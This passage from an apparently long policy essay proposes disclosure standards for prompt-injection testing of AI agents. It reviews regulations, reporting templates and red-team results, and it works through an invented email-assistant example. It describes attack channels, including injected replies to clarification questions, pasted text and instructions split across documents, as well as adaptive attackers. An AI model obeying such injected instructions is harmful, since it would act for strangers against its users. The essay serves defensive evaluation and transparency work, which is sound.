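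| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Anthropic, with external review of Risk Reports | Not established |
| Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks | Voluntary | Not established | Not established |
| SB 53 | Binding | California's attorney general | No |
| RAISE Act | Due to bind from January 2027 | New York's attorney general | No |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | The EU's AI Office | No |
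| EU code of practice | Voluntary | The EU's AI Office | No |
| CAISI's guidance on hijacking tests | Voluntary | Nobody | No; it advises on how to test |

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. A promise to publish prompt-injection results would therefore become enforceable if the developer included it in that framework. But OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the law, so a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework may remain voluntary.

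OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The board of directors can reverse that decision. OpenAI has outsiders test its safeguards when it decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available.

Outsiders may soon see more of OpenAI's safety work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Safeguards could include defences against prompt injection, but they could also include filters that block questions about biological weapons, so assessors could examine safeguards without testing for prompt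 injection.

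## What a disclosure standard should require

Current rules require so little disclosure about prompt injection that a standard would have to start out voluntary. Researchers and governments have published several templates for reporting AI tests, and a standard for interactive agents could take most of its structure from them.

### Existing proposals

The most developed template comes from a different area of AI safety. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list what a developer should report about tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum version and a full-credit version. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer shows it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the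 report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but for most individual tests they met fewer than half. Developers could therefore have improved their reports a good deal by copying one another. They could also borrow from one another's injection reports, since Anthropic gives results with safeguards on and off, Meta names its harness, and OpenAI describes what its attacker could see and change.

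The broadest survey of agents is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which records 45 facts about each of 30 agents as of the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card about the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. A security firm had tried to break into HubSpot's Breeze agents, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results, so knowing that the test took place doesn't help a buyer much.

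Government templates mostly don't cover how to report prompt-injection robustness for agents. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) cover datasets and models in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST. They leave out whole AI systems, including the classifiers that developers run alongside a model, because they found too little established practice to build on. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, excludes red-team testing and evaluations of agents, and an injection test is usually both. NIST's other draft, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers agents, but only in automated benchmarks.

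*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, comes nearest to listing what a standard should require. It recommends that security claims report task performance and attack outcomes together, along with the versions of the model and harness, the agent's permissions, its computing budget and the exact trust boundary, meaning which inputs the system trusts. For interactive agents, a standard must also require developers to describe the conversation.

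### A minimum set and a fuller set

A developer that has run a test already has almost all the facts in the minimum set below. The fuller set requires more testing.

| Subject | Minimum set | The fuller set adds |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | A result for each surface on sale, or the words "not tested" | The kinds of task on which attacks succeed most |
| Interaction | Who could send the agent messages during the test | Separate results for clarification, confirmation, later requests and work that continues across sessions |
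| Channel | Where the attacker's text arrived | A result for every channel that outsiders can reach, including replies and pasted text |
| Attacker | Fixed or adaptive, what the attacker knew, and attempts per scenario | Results at several attempt budgets, the number of turns if the attacker converses, and the spread between repeated searches |
| Set-up | Versions of the model and harness, which safeguards were on, and the date | Results with safeguards off, at the default setting and at the strictest |
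| Questions to the user | How many runs ended in a question, and how those runs scored | How often the agent asks in harmless and in attacked tasks, and what happens after the user approves or refuses |
| Counts | Scenarios, attempts, successes, scenarios broken, and what counted as a success | Confidence intervals that allow for related runs |
| Ordinary work | Share of harmless tasks finished in the same set-up | How often safeguards interrupted harmless tasks |
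| Continuity | Whether the test has changed since the last report | One model's score on both the old and the new test |
| Omissions | Interactions and channels that the developer did not test | The reason for each omission |

The standard should first require developers to report results separately for each surface. Muse Spark 1.1's results varied so much between tests that a buyer of a coding agent would have learned almost nothing from one overall figure. VentureBeat advises buyers to treat any surface without a published rate as untested. Developers can make this clear by writing "not tested" for each surface they did not test, so buyers don't have to guess.

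The interaction line takes the least effort to fill in. Writing "No user replied during this test" would settle a question that the cards from Anthropic and OpenAI leave open. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing defences, states that it does not evaluate adaptive attackers who work over several turns, so readers don't have to infer this from the method. The channel needs its own line because Claude Opus 5.5 became more resistant to instructions in tool results but less resistant to instructions in pasted text.

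The largest group of items in the fuller set concerns the attacker. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker, argues that a fixed collection of attacks measures robustness only to those attacks, and reports how the share of scenarios broken changes with the number of attempts allowed. With such a curve, readers would not have to estimate the success rate at 200 attempts from the rate at one, which is unreliable. Fixed attacks remain common. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all five benchmarks it compared used template attacks not written for the particular tasks.

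An adaptive attacker's search is partly random, so its success rate varies between runs, and developers rarely report this variation. *Divide and Inject* (2026) ran two attack methods three times each on the same 81 combinations of task and goal. The success rates had standard deviations between 0.7 and 5.8 percentage points, depending on the method and the model. A three-point difference between two models may therefore reflect only a lucky search against one of them. Readers also need to know which models the attacker was trained against. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) discloses that the attacker in its injection test had trained against Claude models, and it urges caution when comparing models.

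The set-up line should include a date because developers can change safeguards without releasing a new model. The fuller set should include a separate result for the default setting, since many customers never change it. Anthropic's browser results, for example, cover only the two extreme settings.

The line on questions is included because OpenAI's tests of dots don't show what happened after a dot consulted its user. For the fuller set, a developer could report the paired runs suggested earlier, one with a simulated user who approves everything and one with a simulated user who approves nothing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) includes the rate of approval requests among its proposed metrics, partly to measure how inconvenient a defence is.

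A report needs counts as well as percentages, because small tests can fail to detect even large differences. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, two ways of wording an attack differed by 35 percentage points, but with only 20 scenarios the difference was not statistically significant. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that gets 87 right may therefore be no better.

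A score on ordinary tasks helps show whether an agent is safe only because it does little. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), most injection benchmarks measure safety but not usefulness, with AgentDojo and WASP as the main exceptions. Anthropic also reported its result of zero for Opus 5 in the browser without a measure of usefulness. The continuity line would have linked the two tests that OpenAI retired in September to their replacements.

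### An imagined email assistant

Suppose a developer sells an email assistant and publishes the entry below. The entry is invented except for its two attack success rates, which Sehwag and colleagues measured for o3, one with complete requests and the other with an attack in the reply to a clarification question.

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Surface and set-up | Email assistant, default settings, mail filter on, tested in November 2026 |
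| Attacker | Fixed text, no knowledge of the task, one attempt per scenario |
| Complete request, attack in an email | 9 of 500 scenarios, 1.8% (95% interval 0.9% to 3.4%) |
| Clarification, attack in the user's reply | 68 of 200 scenarios, 34.0% (27.8% to 40.8%) |
| Questions to the user | The assistant asks for clarification in 20% of tasks; a simulated user answers |
| Ordinary work | Finishes 91% of harmless tasks after a complete request, 84% after a clarification |
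| Not tested | Adaptive attacks, pasted text, later requests, memory across sessions |

A developer who ran only a single-shot test would publish 1.8%. To estimate the rate across both kinds of task, weight each rate by how often that kind of task occurs:

0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 34.0% = 8.2%

In 1,000 attacked tasks, the single-shot figure implies 18 successful attacks and the blended figure implies about 82. Of those 82, 68 come from the 200 tasks in which the assistant asks a question.

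The calculation assumes, above all, that the attacker can reach both channels equally often. Every attacked task contains one attack, and whenever the assistant asks a question, that attack is in the reply. For most products this is too pessimistic. If f is the share of attacks on clarification tasks that arrive in the reply, and the others arrive in an email and succeed 1.8% of the time, the blended rate is

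1.8% + 0.2 × f × (34.0% − 1.8%)

The result is 5.0% when f is one half, 2.4% when it is one in ten, and 1.9% when it is one in a hundred, which is hardly different from the single-shot figure. Since no one has published data on f, the developer should describe who can write to each channel, and the buyer will have to estimate the rest.

The calculation also depends on several smaller assumptions. Sehwag and colleagues measured the 34.0% only on tasks where o3 asked a question. On those same tasks, the rate for complete requests was about 2.7%, not 1.8%, so part of the contrast comes from riskier tasks. The calculation also assumes that the assistant asks questions equally often in attacked and harmless tasks, but an attacker might plant a contradictory detail in an email to provoke a question. o3 is also an old model, and a newer one could have a much smaller gap.

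The developer should publish each part of this sum so that readers can calculate the blended rate for their own use. At a company whose staff write careful requests, the assistant might ask questions in 5% of tasks, which would give a blended rate of 3.4%. If it asked in 40% of tasks, the rate would be 14.7%. Publishing only the blended rate would also reward the developer for training the assistant never to ask. That could lower the rate to 1.8%, but the assistant would then guess who "everyone on the project" is and send the summary to the wrong people. The score for ordinary work is included to reveal such errors.

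### Objections to disclosure

Developers who worry that detailed reports will help attackers can still publish most items in the two sets, which are counts and test conditions and don't contain anything an attacker could paste into an email. The newsletter writer tairc, in *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, recommends publishing the system's boundary, the threat model and the test coverage, and keeping reusable attack text private. ISED separates three audiences (the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's owner) so that evaluators can give each a different level of detail.

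This reply is good but incomplete, because a rate can help an attacker even when the attack itself isn't published. An attacker who reads the imagined entry learns that replies are about 19 times as vulnerable as emails. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that evaluation results can help malicious actors as well as customers choosing a model. But attackers can often find a weakness by trying, and customers can't protect a channel they don't know is weak. Still, a developer who has just found a serious weakness has a fair reason to fix it before publishing the rate. A standard could allow a delay of a few months if the developer states in the report that a result is missing and an independent body confirms that it has seen the result, as McCaslin and colleagues propose for dangerous biological details.

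Cost is a weaker objection to the minimum set than to the fuller one. Recording who could speak during a test takes almost no time or money. Amironesei and Dunietz note that documentation takes time and money and can slow a release, but can also save work later. Even a first clarification test need not be large. If no attack succeeds in 300 independent scenarios, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the attack success rate, and 300 runs are about 4% of the 7,124 behind Claude Fable 5.1's Gray Swan score. The developer could also adapt existing tasks, as Sehwag and colleagues did, instead of writing all 300 scenarios from scratch.

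Testing persistent sessions and approvals is more expensive. A memory test needs many tasks in each run, and a realistic approval test needs paid participants, who are slow. A large developer can afford this, but a small firm that builds an agent on someone else's model may not be able to. ISED suggests that expectations should be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact. On that principle, the fuller set should apply first to agents that can send messages or move money for many users, and a small firm could begin with the minimum set.

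A third worry is that developers will train on any public test, after which its scores will mean little, but the standard doesn't require anyone to publish a test set. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing a single example, which shows readers what a private test is like without revealing much of it. ISED proposes holding back part of every test set and having impartial bodies run that part. NIST has started a similar programme, which tests models on data they have not seen before. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it will begin with models that process images and text, so it does not yet solve the problem for agents.

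Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, complain that developers often keep the benchmarks in their system cards private, which prevents others from reproducing the results or tracking the risk over time. Developers can also still train on the tests they keep private. Even if every test stays secret, a standard can distort training. Developers who have to report a clarification score, for example, may train their agents to handle one missing detail and one reply, and neglect longer exchanges. *The Devil is in the Context* points out that success on one benchmark doesn't show that an agent is protected against the wider range of attacks. Some attacks, for instance, split an instruction across several documents so that it takes effect only when the agent has read them all. The only remedy is to keep adding tests, which brings back the problem of cost.

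Differences between products, which some developers will raise as an objection to a common standard, are a reason to describe the test conditions, because readers will compare the scores anyway. An email assistant that can only draft messages, for example, faces different attacks from a coding agent that can run any command. Reed and colleagues give an example from biology of why test conditions matter. On a multiple-choice version of a virology test, OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so the newer model appeared to be no more capable. On the harder version that the test's creators recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Readers who knew that OpenAI had used the multiple-choice version would have been less quick to conclude that o3 was no more capable.

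Full descriptions still won't make a browser result comparable with a mailbox result. For that, developers would need to run a common test as well as tests of their own products. *AgentSecBench* gives every defence the same tasks and attack budget, because a comparison means little if one defence faces stronger attacks. But attacks are better suited to some models than others, so a common test can support only rough groupings, and small gaps in a ranking will remain unreliable.

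The last objection is that all these scores measure the wrong thing, because it matters much less whether the model can be fooled if the system around it keeps untrusted text away from decisions. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) covers a preprint by James Peters-Gill and colleagues that extends this kind of design to teams of agents. No attack succeeded on their benchmark, but on a separate benchmark, average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards applied to each agent individually.

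This is a strong argument for buying well-designed systems and for not judging one by its model's score alone, but it is a weaker argument against disclosure, because buyers also need evidence that the design works. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out that earlier defences also had low reported attack success rates until they faced stronger attackers. For the newer designs, it sets out a test in which the attacker knows the policy and may try to persuade the user to approve an action. This persuasion matters for interactive agents because a system that stops every doubtful action and asks the user leaves the decision to a person, who may approve it. A design that trusts everything the user types may also offer no protection when the user's reply contains a stranger's text.

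An attack success rate is sometimes the wrong kind of evidence. If the software around an assistant can send mail only to addresses the user has typed in, a customer learns more from that fact than from 10,000 failed attacks. The standard should therefore let a developer state such a guarantee in place of a rate. The statement would have to name the actions that untrusted text can never cause, the channels the system treats as trusted, and the cases in which a user can override the rule. The developer would still report attack tests for anything the guarantee doesn't cover.

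### Self-reporting, outside testing and audit

A developer can test its own agent before release, with every safeguard and setting available, and no outsider can match that access. But the developer also has the most to gain from a low number. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning of what companies may do with evidence about their own products. Selective reporting is more likely than fraud. A developer might run six tests and describe only the four that went well, and each published figure would still be true. The lines on omissions and continuity make selective reporting harder, but only if the developer fills them in honestly.

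Outside testers reduce that problem and can use the same attacker on several companies' models. For the Beam model, Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of agents working on coding and personal assistant tasks. It inserted injections where any malicious stranger could plausibly have put text, then had Beam continue from there. The agent could achieve each attack's goal in a single turn, apparently without a reply from the user. Hiring an outside tester therefore doesn't by itself ensure that interaction is tested, and developers have to ask for a test that includes a conversation.

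Outside testers have interests too. Some sell protection against the attacks they measure, and others depend on developers for access and income. Gray Swan designed its public competition with developers whose models it tested and with the British and American government institutes, according to its *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*. Such cooperation can improve a test, and ISED advises disclosing the relationship so that readers can judge it. Government testers have less of a commercial stake. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists agent security among CAISI's evaluations, including the robustness of frontier models to new attacks. But a government body can choose which models to examine and how much to publish, so customers can't count on a result for the product they use.

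In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's records but doesn't necessarily launch any attacks. For the imagined email assistant, an auditor could confirm that the developer ran 200 clarification scenarios, read a sample of the 132 that it scored as safe, and look for tests that are missing from the report. This is the best way to catch selective reporting, and it lets the auditor read attack text without making it public. Readers also need to know the conditions the auditor worked under, including what data they could see, what resources they had and who reviewed their work. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a checklist for reporting such conditions, which developers could add to existing system cards.

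The three approaches suit different parts of the standard. Developers can report the minimum set with every release. Outside testers are most useful for the attack tests in the fuller set, especially on products that can send messages or spend money. Auditors could check a sample of reports each year, along with any result that a developer has withheld for security reasons. However, an audit can't make up for a weak test. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their criteria concern the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation itself, and an auditor could correctly certify a report as accurate even if it covered only attacks that no competent attacker would use.
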